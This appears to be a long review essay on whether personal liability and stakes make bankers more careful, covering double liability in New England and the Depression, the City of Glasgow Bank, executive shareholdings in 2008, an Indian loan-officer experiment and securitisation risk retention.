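Under American common law, a woman's money and other movable property became her husband's when they married, and his creditors could take it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the law took effect. Two bank presidents in the same town could therefore run similar banks under the same rules but have very different amounts to lose.

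*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used this accident of timing to study New England's national banks from 1867 to 1880. National banks held federal charters, and all had double liability. Their summary for the economic research website VoxEU gives the example of a banker and his wife who own $100 each. He invests $75 in his bank, which fails, so he loses the $75 and owes another $75. If they married before the law, depositors can collect the full sum from the couple's remaining $125, which leaves them with $50. If they married after it, depositors can take only the $25 he has left, and the couple keep her $100.

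Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018) had set out their data in an earlier working paper with the same title. They traced 546 of the 687 men who ran these banks between 1867 and 1873 through marriage records and the 1870 census. Roughly a quarter had married under the new laws. The table compares these protected presidents' banks with others in the same county:

| Measure | Average bank | Difference if the president was protected |
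|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities as a share of capital, 1867–73 | 134% | +9 points |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of 1873 loans | 6% | +4 points |
| Mortgages, which national banks could not normally make, as a share of 1873 loans | 4% | +3 points |
| Total profit from 1873 to 1878 as a share of 1873 capital | 26% | −4 points |
| Deposits in 1878 compared with 1873 | about 1% higher | 12% lower |
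| Loans in 1878 compared with 1873 | about 10% lower | 8% lower still |

Presidents with less to lose made more loans for each dollar of capital. The gap was 7 to 10 points with most sets of controls, and 4.5 points when Koudijs and colleagues compared the same bank under different presidents. They were also slower to admit losses. Before 1873 their banks had no more overdue loans than other banks but wrote off fewer, which made it easier to keep paying dividends. Much of the illegal lending was discovered only after the panic of 1873, because banks had recorded it as something safer.

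Protected presidents were also ten years younger on average, and 45 percent of them had remarried after a wife's death, compared with 11 percent of the others. Koudijs and colleagues adjusted for age and age at first marriage, and found no sign that future bankers had postponed their weddings to gain protection. The differences in leverage and losses were also largest where the wife's family had been rich compared with the husband's. This pattern is hard to explain by youth or temperament, but it is what one would expect if the protected money was the cause.

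Elijah Drew, who founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872, shows how a bank owner could escape liability. He held 15 percent of the shares, but the family's money belonged to his wife, who inherited $250,000 in 1873. A federal examiner complained for years about the bank's low reserves, doubtful loans and questionable bookkeeping. When the bank collapsed in January 1877, the government claimed $140,000 from Drew but collected nothing, because he had mortgaged his one large asset, a hotel, for more than it was worth. His wife had promised to support the bank but changed her mind when she learned how much it had lost.

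More careful bankers might have lent too little to useful businesses. To check, Koudijs and colleagues looked at which of 912 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, a new technology that needed a large investment. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have it, and it made no difference whether protected or unprotected presidents controlled that capital. This is reassuring, but it covers only one technology in one year, so cautious bankers may still have turned away other good borrowers.

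In this study, leverage before 1873 is evidence about ordinary risk, and losses afterwards are evidence about a tail event. The dollar value of American industrial production fell by more than a third between 1873 and 1878, but the average bank still made a profit. The estimates therefore mostly describe smaller profits rather than ruin, and the effect on profits is only borderline statistically significant. All of these bankers had double liability, so the study compares people with more and less to lose and doesn't show what bankers with no extra liability would have done.

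### Neighbouring states in the Great Depression

The best evidence for that comparison comes from state-chartered banks, whose shareholders had double liability in some states and limited liability in others. In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (2021), Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues followed about 4,200 of these banks from the end of 1928 to February 1933. They matched six states with limited liability to neighbours with double liability, such as Alabama with Georgia and Connecticut with Massachusetts. They compared only banks of similar size. The states in each pair were in the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional reserve banks responded differently to the crisis.

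They counted a bank as distressed if it closed for good, if another bank took it over, if it closed temporarily, or if it had to raise new capital to replace losses:

| Outcome | Double liability | Limited liability |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for good | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Taken over | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| Closed temporarily | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Raised capital after losses | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Any of these | 29% | 37% |

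Overall, distress was 8.4 percentage points, or 29 percent, more common under limited liability. The gap appeared in all eight pairs of neighbours, and one this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred if liability made no difference.

Takeovers account for most of the gap. In these years, a takeover usually rescued a bank that had lost much of its capital. The merging banks wrote down capital in 84 percent of the takeovers for which Aldunate and colleagues had figures. The result would be weaker if healthy banks had been merging for business reasons.

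The states might have differed in something other than liability. Aldunate and colleagues checked capital requirements, lending restrictions, the quality of supervision and rules on opening branches, and found that none was consistently stricter on one side. Adjusting for all four reduced the gap to 6.3 points. Risky banks might also have chosen a state charter to avoid the double liability that came with a national one, but the gap was at least as large among banks too small to qualify for a national charter. When the researchers used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to measure how badly the depression had hit each state, the gap rose to 10 points but became less certain. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

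In 1928, before the crash, the two groups of banks had similar ratios of debt to assets and similar amounts of cash for each dollar of deposits. Taleb and Sandis's account of hidden tail risk predicts this similarity, because people who can pass on losses should take risks that don't show until disaster comes.

Another possible explanation is that owners with limited liability lent as carefully as their neighbours until 1929 and took more risks only once their banks were in trouble. Under limited liability, an owner whose shares are nearly worthless has little more to lose and may take a long shot, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Under double liability, that owner could still have to make a second payment. Aldunate and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, because bank reports of the time contain little information about the quality of loans. In both, owners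 were more careful when they had more to lose, but only the first involves risks hidden during the good years.

This study is the most directly relevant to tail events, and the effect it estimates is substantial but not enormous. If liability explains the whole gap, double liability prevented between a fifth and a quarter of the cases of distress that would otherwise have occurred. Nearly three in ten banks with double liability still became distressed.

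### Do protected depositors stop watching?

Double liability also protected depositors, because the shareholders' extra payments went towards repaying them. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) argue in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* that this gave depositors less reason to watch their bank. A bank has a strong reason to be careful if its depositors will withdraw their money at the first bad news, so protecting depositors could undo some or all of the benefit of making owners more cautious.

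In a simplified version of their model, a depositor who hears bad news about a bank must choose between taking out $1 now and waiting for a promised $r$. A sound bank pays with probability $p_G$ and a reckless one with the lower probability $p_B$. If the bank fails, its shareholders pay the depositor $e$, which is zero under limited liability. A depositor who thinks the bank is reckless with probability $\alpha$ withdraws if

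$$(1-\alpha)\,[\,p_G r + (1-p_G)e\,] + \alpha\,[\,p_B r + (1-p_B)e\,] < 1$$

Suppose a bank promises $1.10 for each dollar deposited, and a sound bank pays 99 percent of the time while a reckless one pays 85 percent of the time. With limited liability, depositors withdraw once they are more than 58 percent sure that the bank is reckless. If shareholders would owe them 20 cents per dollar deposited if the bank failed, that threshold rises to 72 percent. The bank can therefore take more risk before its depositors leave, and we can't tell from theory alone whether this outweighs the owners' extra caution.

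Anderson and colleagues tested the idea on 302 banks outside the largest cities of New York, where state banks had double liability, and New Jersey, where they had limited liability. All the banks belonged to the Federal Reserve System and followed its rules. The study compared state banks with national banks in each state. National banks had double liability, so the two groups differed in liability only in New Jersey. From December 1925 to June 1929, the study found no sign that double liability made banks hold more cash or more capital. In the depression that followed, deposits at the limited-liability banks shrank by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months. This was a large difference, since the typical bank in the sample was losing 2.79 percent over the same interval.

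Depositors had noticed the difference in protection well before the crisis. In 1925 and 1927, New Jersey's state banks offered a top deposit rate about 1.6 percentage points higher than that of national banks in the state with similar cash and capital.

Both papers on the Great Depression found that banks held about the same cash and capital before the crash whatever the liability rule. Both also found that deposits fell faster at banks with limited liability, though in Aldunate and colleagues' data this difference could easily be chance. Anderson and colleagues conclude that deposits fell faster because unprotected depositors were quicker to punish their banks. Aldunate and colleagues reply that the banks with limited liability were in worse condition, as their higher failure rate shows, so depositors had good reason to leave.

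Anderson and colleagues did not examine bank failures. They adjusted for each bank's cash and capital, but those figures would not reveal bad loans. Their finding that double liability did not reduce risk therefore applies to visible, ordinary risk. Their evidence on deposits, however, comes from a tail event, and it favours double liability in one respect, because steadier deposits make runs less likely.

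Steadier deposits, which could reduce failures without any extra caution by owners, seem to explain some but not most of the lower failure rate among banks with double liability. Aldunate and colleagues examined the reasons that officials recorded for permanent closures. The additional closures under limited liability came mainly from unpaid loans, and heavy withdrawals contributed only about 30 percent as much. Depositors may have watched protected banks less closely, but if so, the harm was too small to cancel the benefits in 1929–33.

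Anderson and colleagues suggest that the New England study found a clearer effect on risk because depositors could not easily know when a banker had married, and so had no reason to watch some banks more than others. But Koudijs and colleagues found that during the panic of 1873, deposits fell about 7 percent more at banks with protected presidents. Depositors seem to have known something about either the presidents' finances or the quality of the banks' loans.

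### Ordinary years and crises

As Aldunate and colleagues summarise it, an earlier study by the economic historian Richard Grossman (2001) compared bank failure rates across American states from 1892 to 1930. Banks in states with limited liability failed more often in normal times but less often in banking crises, especially in 1930. This suggests that double liability may help against ordinary risks but have no effect, or even do harm, in a tail event.

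Calling on shareholders for money may do damage in a crisis, when they may need the cash for their own businesses. But Grossman used statewide totals, which hide differences in the size and location of banks. Before matching, state banks in Aldunate and colleagues' double-liability states were on average about four times as large as those across the border, and the crisis hit small rural banks hardest. Their comparison of similar neighbouring banks is better evidence for the years after 1929, although it covers only one crisis.

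Other studies have mixed results. According to Aldunate and colleagues, Tyler Goodspeed (2019) found the opposite pattern in American data from before 1863, with limited-liability banks more likely to fail in the panic of 1837 and no clear difference in quiet years. Kris Mitchener (2005) found no significant link between liability and bank closures across American counties from 1929 to 1933. Results also differ in two studies of the variability of bank asset values, a measure of ordinary risk. Benjamin Esty found more variability under limited liability in a sample of 84 banks in the early twentieth century, while Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson found less among about 40 New York City banks between 1929 and 1933.

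There is therefore fairly good evidence that liability affects behaviour, especially where managers themselves had more to lose, but the evidence that it prevents failures in a crisis comes mainly from one careful study of one depression.

### The City of Glasgow Bank

Even if double liability makes bankers somewhat more careful, unlimited liability does not necessarily work better. The best-known example is the City of Glasgow Bank, whose 1,819 shareholders, directors included, were liable without limit. The bank, which had 133 branches and £1 million of capital, failed in October 1878 with losses of £6.2 million (Goodhart and Postel-Vinay, 2024, *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform*).

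If every shareholder had been able to pay, each would have owed about six times the value of their shares to cover the losses. Most could not, and the law made the others pay the unpaid portion. The liquidators eventually demanded 27.5 times the value of each share, and only 254 shareholders were still solvent at the end. Depositors got all their money back.

The directors kept lending to firms that were bankrupt or nearly so, instead of accepting the losses early, even though they risked losing everything they owned. They hid this lending with false balance sheets, and all seven executive directors went to prison.

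Goodhart and Postel-Vinay point out that some of the bank's directors may not have owned much. Four of the seven owed the bank money, one of them more than £73,000. Three had sold shares in the years before the failure, including two who sold most of their holdings. One of these two sold £5,000 worth in January 1878 and kept £1,000. Even unlimited liability does little to deter a director who is already close to ruin, and directors are most likely to be in that position when their bank is failing and the largest losses can build up.

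Liability also fell on people who had no control over the bank. Ordinary shareholders met once a year to elect directors and look at a balance sheet, which in this case was false. They could neither see the danger nor reduce it, so their liability could not have deterred the bad loans. It did repay the depositors, but it ruined more than 1,500 shareholders.

One spectacular failure doesn't show that unlimited liability was generally useless. In 1875, Great Britain and Ireland still had 82 banks with unlimited liability and 52 with limited liability, although banks had been free to choose limited liability since 1858. Many banks preferred unlimited liability because it reassured depositors.

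### Abolition and proposals for a return

The public outcry over the failure of the City of Glasgow Bank led to the Companies Act of 1879. The act added reserve liability, a middle option between limited and unlimited liability, under which shareholders owed a fixed extra sum only if the bank failed. Banks gradually moved to limited liability. According to the historian John Turner, shareholders' capital, including what they could still be made to pay, covered about 70 percent of British deposits in 1885 and only 15 percent by 1921.

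Double liability disappeared in the United States soon after 1933. It had become deeply unpopular during the Depression because many shareholders received demands for money when they were already in financial trouble, and many of them had played no part in running the banks. It had also been an unreliable source of repayment. In the 1870s the federal regulator collected only 41 percent of what it demanded from shareholders of failed national banks. Federal deposit insurance and closer supervision also seemed to make the rule unnecessary.

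The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in 1992 that "the nation took a wrong turn when it abandoned double liability" for government insurance. Since the 2008 crisis, several economists have proposed restoring double liability. Peter Conti-Brown suggested in 2012 that shareholders of the largest banks should choose between holding more capital and paying a share of the cost of any bailout.

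Restoring the old rule for all shareholders would probably do less good now than it did then. Aldunate and colleagues suspect that most of the effect they found came from managers and directors, who typically held large stakes in the 1920s. Bank shares are now spread among far more people, most of whom have no more influence than the shareholders in Glasgow did.

Goodhart and Postel-Vinay (2026), in *The case for tiered liability*, want liability to depend on a person's role. Ordinary shareholders would keep limited liability, while senior executives, who have both the information and the power, would be liable for a set multiple of their stake, such as two or three times. They argue that Parliament could and should have adopted this approach in 1879. William Mitchell, a Scottish solicitor, had proposed unlimited liability for directors alone, and a member of Parliament moved a similar amendment.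 The Chancellor, Stafford Northcote, rejected it at once because it would discourage good men from becoming directors.

Goodhart and Postel-Vinay think the objection was overstated, since banks with unlimited liability had no trouble attracting wealthy and able people. They still take it seriously for today's banks, and would pay executives extra for accepting the liability and set up a special court of appeal for disputed cases. A fixed salary supplement would leave the threat of liability intact, but larger bonuses for good years could again reward executives for taking hidden risks.

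The size of an executive's shareholding also matters more than the multiple applied to it. Liability of three times a small shareholding may be trivial next to the executive's pay, so Goodhart and Postel-Vinay would require executives to hold stakes that are large compared with both their pay and the bank's debts.

The New England evidence suggests counting the family's wealth as well. VoxEU reports that Dick Fuld, the former head of the failed investment bank Lehman Brothers, sold his wife a $13.5 million Florida house for $100 in 2009. The nineteenth-century laws guarded against this manoeuvre by protecting what a wife brought to the marriage or later acquired, but not what her husband transferred to her.

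## Evidence from bankers' pay, shareholdings and retained loans

Proposals to make bank executives hold large stakes in their banks assume that people with more to lose run safer banks. The 2008 financial crisis tested this assumption in a rare, high-impact event, and the results are discouraging. At the end of 2006, the heads of the large American banks already had a great deal to lose, yet over the next two years their banks suffered the largest losses since the Great Depression.

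### Chief executives' shares in 2008

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) covers the pay and holdings of 95 chief executives of American banks and investment banks at the end of 2006. The median chief executive held $35.6 million in shares and options in their own bank, and the typical stake was about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had about $1.06 billion in his bank, and Dick Fuld of Lehman Brothers had $912 million.

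Fahlenbrach and Stulz calculated how many dollars each executive's stake would gain or lose if the share price moved by 1 percent. They compared this figure with the bank's performance during the crisis, adjusting for the bank's size, its share return in 2006 and the ratio of its book value to its market value. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A stake 4.7 times as large, which is one standard deviation on the scale they used, went with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008, and a return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) 10.5 points lower between mid-2007 and September 2008. The pattern remained when they left out the investment banks, so Bear Stearns and Lehman did not produce it.

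Cash bonuses and share options, which critics of bankers' pay usually blame, made no measurable difference. But among deposit-taking banks, each extra percentage point of tier 1 capital was associated with a share return about 4 percentage points higher.

The finding that large stakes did harm is less secure than the finding that they did no good. An executive's dollar gain from a 1 percent rise in the share price is the fraction of the bank the executive owns multiplied by 1 percent of its market value. Once Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjust for market value, the fraction owned should give almost the same answer as the dollar gain. But when they used the fraction owned, the estimated harm to share returns was little more than half as large and could easily have been due to chance. Neither measure gave any sign that larger stakes helped.

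The executives shared the losses. Fahlenbrach and Stulz followed the trades of 80 of them, and more than three quarters reported no sales. They also searched for hedges, which American law requires executives to report, and found none. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million, about half the value of the shares held at the end of 2006. The median loss was $5.1 million, or roughly two years of the median chief executive's pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz infer that the executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders and did not see the crash coming. If so, the prospect of sharing the losses could not have deterred them, even though they were the people best placed to see the danger.

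The study is a limited test of skin in the game. It mostly compares executives with large stakes to executives with larger ones, so it can't show how a bank would have fared under someone with no stake. It also measures losses to shareholders, whereas the rule is meant to protect everyone else.

### Money already taken out

Fahlenbrach and Stulz started counting at the end of 2006. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, went back to 2000 and added up what the five top executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman had received by the time the banks collapsed. The figures are in millions of 2009 dollars and leave out salaries:

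| | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Value of holdings at the start | 798 | 601 |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–08 | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options, 2000–08 | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what remained after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total received | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Gain over the starting value | 664 | 413 |

Anyone who held shares in either bank throughout those years lost most of their investment, while both teams of executives made large net gains. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses it had paid for the record profits of 2004 to 2006.

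The totals don't show how much individual results varied. Cayne started with a stake worth $360 million and received $388 million over nine years, so he roughly broke even, while Fuld started with $301 million and received $523 million. Each man lost more than $900 million on paper from the peak share prices of early 2007.

Both banks made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay. This did little to tie long-serving executives to the bank's future, because they always had older shares they were free to sell, and both teams sold shares every year. Excluding one member of each team who left before 2008, the executives sold more shares between 2000 and 2007 than they still held when the banks collapsed.

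Early share sales matter especially when tail risk is hidden, because steady profits push up the share price before any loss occurs. An executive who sells part of their stake each year keeps the proceeds when the loss comes.

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the losses of 2008 do not prove that the incentives were sound, which seems right. They do not claim that the chance to cash out caused the risk-taking. They accept that people who kept so many shares cannot have expected an imminent collapse, and that pay may have had no effect on executives who saw no risk. Their evidence covers only two banks, chosen because they had collapsed. In most quarters of 2007 and 2008, the chief executives in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's larger sample sold about 2 percent of their shares and received new ones that roughly replaced them.

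### Why a larger shareholding can mean more risk

A second reply to Fahlenbrach and Stulz is that shares are a poor way of sharing a bank's losses, because their value can't fall below zero. As a group, the banks in their sample had about $8 of owners' capital for every $100 of assets. That is slightly less than the firm with $10 million from its owners and $90 million from lenders, whose owners gained on average from an even gamble at the lenders' expense. If a similar gamble is worth $6 billion on average to a bank's shareholders, a chief executive who owns 0.1 percent of the shares gains $6 million on average, and one who owns 1 percent gains $60 million. The larger stake makes the gamble more attractive, unless the executive fears the loss enough to refuse the gamble. If the government guarantees the deposits, taxpayers bear part of the cost, and depositors have no reason to demand a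 higher interest rate.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz recognise the argument but could not test it properly. They counted only share options when measuring how much each executive would gain from greater volatility. This is a common shortcut because the effect is negligible for the shares of a typical company, but they note that it may not be for banks, which borrow much more. Their result that this incentive did no harm therefore leaves out what may be its main source. They also cite Crawford, Ezzell and Miles (1995), who found that after deregulation American banks tied their chief executives' pay more closely to shareholders' gains, and that the change was greatest at the banks with the least capital. Crawford and colleagues saw this as a sign of moral hazard created by deposit insurance.

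Overconfidence could also produce this pattern. An executive who is too sure of the bank's prospects will both keep more of its shares and take more risks with it, so overconfidence, rather than the large stake, would be causing the risk-taking. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's figures are consistent with this. The median chief executive owned 0.4 percent of the bank in shares, but 1.0 percent when they included options the executive could have exercised but chose to keep. Malmendier and Tate identified overconfident executives by much the same habit. Taleb and Sandis concede that such people take more risk, but reply that ruin will remove them sooner. Cayne, however, still sold his remaining shares for $61 million after Bear Stearns collapsed.

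Modern chief executives largely choose how much stock to keep, so comparing them by their stakes partly compares their temperaments. This may be why the results for 2008 differ from those for New England in the 1870s, where bank presidents with more to lose were more careful. How much those presidents could lose depended partly on when they married, which had nothing to do with their confidence in the bank.

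### An experiment with loan officers

Researchers can get round this problem by assigning pay schemes at random. Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, invited loan officers from several Indian banks to assess real applications for small business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. The typical officer had ten years' experience. A bank had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid, but the officers did not. Each session contained six applications, of which four had become good loans, one had ended in default and one had been turned down by the original bank. About 200 officers made more than 14,000 decisions under three main schemes:

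| Scheme | How it paid | Main effects compared with weak incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, 10 rupees for a refusal | – |
| Volume bonus | A bonus for every loan approved, whatever happened to it | Approvals up by about 8 percentage points from 71 percent, and profit per loan down by up to 5 percent of the typical loan |
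| Strong incentives | A larger reward for a good loan and a penalty for a bad one | Approvals down by 4 points at most, bad loans 11 points less likely to get through, and profit per loan up by about $150 to $175 |

Under the strong incentives, officers read more of each file and so refused more of the applications that should have been refused. They looked at 0.4 more sections per file, on an average of about five. When each extra section cost them 3 rupees, they looked at between 0.8 and 1.2 more, on an average of about four.

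Officers also gave each application a risk rating, which did not affect their pay. Those on the volume bonus gave better ratings to the same applications, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. A bank that paid by volume would therefore get worse loans and records that made those loans look safer. Cole and colleagues cite Agarwal and Ben-David (2012), who found that volume-based pay at an American bank also led to more risk-taking and worse loan performance.

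Delaying the pay weakened the strong incentives considerably. When officers had to buy information, those on strong incentives paid immediately bought 1.2 more sections than the comparison group, while those who had to wait 90 days for the same money bought about 0.5 fewer. The volume bonus did less harm when it was delayed, because the loans approved under it were more profitable. The experiment suggests that a distant penalty, like a distant reward, counts for less, although regulators often recommend deferred pay to make bankers think further ahead. Ninety days is also very short compared with the wait for most tail events.

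One part of the experiment tested skin in the game directly. Normally an officer's earnings for a session could fall to zero but no lower. In some sessions, Cole and colleagues gave officers 200 rupees at the start, which they could lose by approving bad loans. These officers read slightly more and approved slightly fewer loans, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The test was weak because the officers were risking a gift worth less than two hours' pay, not their own savings, and they made only 978 decisions under this arrangement.

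Many of the officers took personality tests, and the overconfident ones responded to the pay schemes in the same way as everyone else. Habits seem to have mattered more than pay. An officer in the top quarter for diligence read at least 45 percent more of each file than one in the bottom quarter, while the strong incentives added about 8 percent when reading was free.

The experiment is good evidence that a prompt penalty makes lenders more careful about ordinary defaults. A third of the applications were bad, and a careful reader could find clues in the files. The experiment does not show how the same officers would handle a risk that causes losses once in a generation and leaves no trace in the file.

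### Keeping a share of the loans

A lender that sells its loans has much the same temptation as a loan officer on a volume bonus. In a securitisation, a company called the sponsor bundles loans and sells securities that pay out as the borrowers repay. Holders of the senior securities are paid first. The holder of the lowest slice, called the first-loss slice, absorbs losses before anyone else and keeps whatever is left after the others are paid. Before 2008 many sponsors sold nearly everything, so they lost little if the borrowers stopped paying.

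The American Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required sponsors to keep at least 5 percent of the credit risk and forbade them to hedge it. The European Union introduced its own 5 percent minimum in January 2011 and enforces it by barring investors in the EU from holding securities from deals that break the rule.

The American rule lets the sponsor choose what to keep. It can hold 5 percent of every slice, or a first-loss slice worth 5 percent of the whole deal, or some of each. Furfine (2018), in *The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages*, points out that the two forms create different incentives. For a bundle of $100 million, and ignoring interest, the sponsor's loss would be:

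| Loss on the whole bundle | Sponsor holds 5% of every slice | Sponsor holds the first $5 million of losses |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.1 million | $2 million |
| $5 million | $0.25 million | $5 million |
| $20 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| $40 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The first-loss slice gives the sponsor a much stronger reason to avoid ordinary defaults than 5 percent of every slice does, but no reason to care how large losses get once the slice is gone. Suppose a sponsor can sell either a bundle that is certain to lose $2 million or one that has a 1 in 20 chance of losing $40 million and otherwise loses nothing. Both lose $2 million on average. A sponsor holding a $5 million first-loss slice expects to lose $2 million on the first bundle and $250,000 on the second, and so prefers the hidden tail risk. A sponsor holding 5 percent of every slice expects to lose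 $100,000 either way. That stake doesn't reward hidden risk, but it gives only a weak reason to take care.

Sponsors also look for cheaper ways to comply. Asset Backed Alert's *EU Throws Curveball at CLO Issuers* (2025) reports that many managers of bundled corporate loans had relied on contracts called conditional sale agreements to satisfy the European rule. In August 2025 the European Commission issued an interpretation that effectively disqualified these contracts.

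### American shops and European homes

The American rule took effect on 24 December 2016 for commercial mortgages, which are loans on buildings such as shops, offices and apartment blocks. It exempted deals guaranteed by government-backed agencies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Furfine studied 62,155 loans that were packaged into securities between January 2014 and March 2018, and measured how the terms of loans under the rule changed relative to those of exempt loans.

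Loans made under the rule were safer but more expensive. They were smaller relative to the building's value by about 3.6 percentage points, their interest rates were about 0.47 points higher, and the building's income covered the loan payments by a wider margin. On a building worth $10 million, a borrower who could previously have raised $6.5 million would now get about $6.14 million and pay about $29,000 a year more in interest on that loan than at the old rate. Sponsors and their partners kept about three times as much risk as before. Lenders rushed loans into deals in the months before the deadline, which suggests that they expected the rule to cost them money.

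Most exempt loans were on apartment blocks, while the others covered every kind of property, so a change in the market for shops or hotels might have distorted the comparison. Furfine repeated it using apartment blocks alone and still found higher interest rates and more cautious terms. He also found that loans under the rule got into trouble less often than expected from their terms. But the data end 15 months after the rule began, so few of these loans had time to fail.

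Hibbeln and Osterkamp (2020), in *The Impact of Skin in the Game on Bank Behavior*, followed European loans for longer. They studied 2.4 million home loans in 156 deals issued between 2009 and 2017, and included only banks that had kept a stake of at least 5 percent in some deals but not in others. This let them compare similar loans from the same bank in the same quarter that differed mainly in whether the bank had kept part of the deal. In every case, the bank that had made the loans continued to collect the payments and deal with borrowers in trouble.

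Banks looked after the loans better when they had kept a stake. They were three times as likely to update a borrower's credit rating or revalue the house. The loans were 58 percent less likely to fall seriously behind, and those that did were 40 percent more likely to recover. When a borrower defaulted, the bank recovered 11 percentage points more of the debt. Losses were about €112 lower per loan per year, or about €1.75 million a year for the average deal.

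Hibbeln and Osterkamp found no sign in the loans' recorded characteristics that banks had put their safer loans into the deals in which they kept a stake. EU law also forbids banks to pick out bad loans for sale, and a supervisor with access to a bank's records can check whether they do. Checking how hard a bank tries to collect is much more difficult, which is probably why the stake made a difference to collection. Some doubt remains because few deals in 2009 and 2010 included a stake and most later ones did. The comparison is therefore partly between older and newer deals, although it adjusts for the loans' characteristics.

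### An 18 percent stake

The market for CRE CLOs, which are bundles of short-term loans to property investors, provides a test of whether a stake larger than 5 percent helps more. The borrowers typically buy a building, renovate it or find new tenants, and then refinance or sell. Mainly for tax reasons, the sponsors keep the first-loss slice and every low-rated slice, together about 18 percent of the average deal. Broxterman, Cordell and colleagues (2025) examined 198 of these deals, worth $143 billion in total, in *Does Skin in the Game Align Incentives?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

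Outside investors in the deals earned more than they would have on comparable securities, and the sponsors' first-loss slices in completed deals beat the S&P 500 by an average of 24 percent. Yet borrowers were falling behind and renegotiating their loans at record rates. The deals appeared to do well partly because sponsors bought distressed loans out of them at full face value, which moved the losses onto the sponsors' own books.

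The sponsors had a good reason to buy bad loans from their deals at face value. Most deals include a test that compares the value of the loans with the amount owed to outside investors. Suppose the test requires a ratio of 120 percent, and $100 million of loans stands behind $82 million of outside securities, a ratio of 122 percent. If a $5 million loan goes bad and counts for only half its value, the ratio drops to 119 percent. The deal then stops paying the sponsor and uses the money to repay senior investors early. If the sponsor buys the loan for $5 million, the deal still passes the test and the sponsor keeps getting paid. The purchase costs the sponsor $2.5 million, but its first-loss slice would have absorbed that loss anyway.

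To investors, skin in the game appears to work here because the sponsor bears the loss. But the record no longer shows how bad the loans are, and the arrangement lasts only as long as the sponsor can keep buying them. Sponsors commonly borrow 50 to 75 percent of the cost of these purchases. In a property crash, bad loans would increase just as the sponsors' own lenders pulled back. A sponsor that expected losses to exceed its whole stake would also have no reason to keep buying. Investors who judge these deals by their past results are therefore exposed to a hidden tail risk, and Broxterman and colleagues doubt that the good performance would survive deeper stress.

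Control over the loans made the problem worse. In about a fifth of the deals, the sponsor was affiliated with both the company that collected payments and the one that handled troubled loans. These sponsors changed loan terms more often and bought out more distressed loans than sponsors without these ties, and their deals recorded fewer defaults. An affiliate of the sponsor is less likely than a separate company to refuse to treat a rescue as a routine change to a loan.

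### Which stakes worked

Stakes improved decisions when they were in particular loans, belonged to the people who chose or looked after those loans, and defaults were frequent enough to cost those people money within months or a few years. Penalties for Indian loan officers and the 5 percent stakes of European banks fit this description, and the American rule on commercial mortgages probably does too. Shares in a whole bank did not measurably help, and executives could sell them long before the losses came. The 18 percent stakes in property deals made sponsors absorb losses, but also gave sponsors a reason to conceal those losses.

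None of the successes comes from a tail event. The American commercial mortgages date from calm years, and the European study covers the euro-area recession but reports only averages for its whole period. The property deals are under strain but have not been through a crash. The only results that cover a crash are those for chief executives in 2008 and for American home loans made in the years before 2008.

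The home-loan results are more encouraging. Begley and Purnanandam (2017), cited by Hibbeln and Osterkamp, found that borrowers fell behind less often in deals with a thicker first-loss slice. But those sponsors were not required to keep anything. A sponsor that knows its loans are good loses less by keeping some of them and can use the stake to reassure buyers, so the thicker slices may have been more a sign of good loans than a cause. A rule that makes every sponsor keep 5 percent weakens that signal.

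There is also an objection to making lenders keep more of the loans they sell. Furfine cites the economist Paul Willen, who argued in 2014 that the crisis was so severe partly because financial firms had too much property risk on their own books. IndyMac, for example, was stuck with loans it had meant to sell. A stake in the loans may make a lender more careful, but if many lenders misjudge the same market, it also makes them more likely to fail at the same time. The record of the double-liability banks of the 1930s is still the best evidence that a personal stake helps in a crash.

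## Whether sharing the loss is necessary and morally required

The double-liability banks suggest that sharing losses can help in a crash, but Taleb and Sandis call their rule "certainly necessary hence mandatory", though perhaps not sufficient, for anyone whose actions might harm others, whatever the context. Evidence that personal stakes help can't show that they are necessary, because something else might help just as much. A single field that stays safe without shared losses would refute the claim.

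Sharing losses might be necessary for safety without being a moral duty, if its drawbacks outweighed the added safety. It might also be a duty even if it made nobody safer. The claim that it is morally required therefore needs its own argument.

### Symmetry, luck and foresight

The moral argument starts from the silver rule that you should not do to others what you would not have them do to you. A banker who would object if a stranger gambled with his savings and kept the winnings should not treat depositors that way. Taleb and Sandis trace the rule to the Greek orator Isocrates and the Jewish sage Hillel, and find similar ideas in "an eye for an eye", the golden rule and Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. They admit that the exact wording of such rules always causes trouble. Under the golden rule, for example, somebody who would like a kiss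 from you ought to kiss you, whether or not you want it. They therefore rely on the symmetry behind the rules and use it to check any moral theory. We should be suspicious of a theory that lets people keep the gains from a risk and pass the losses to others.

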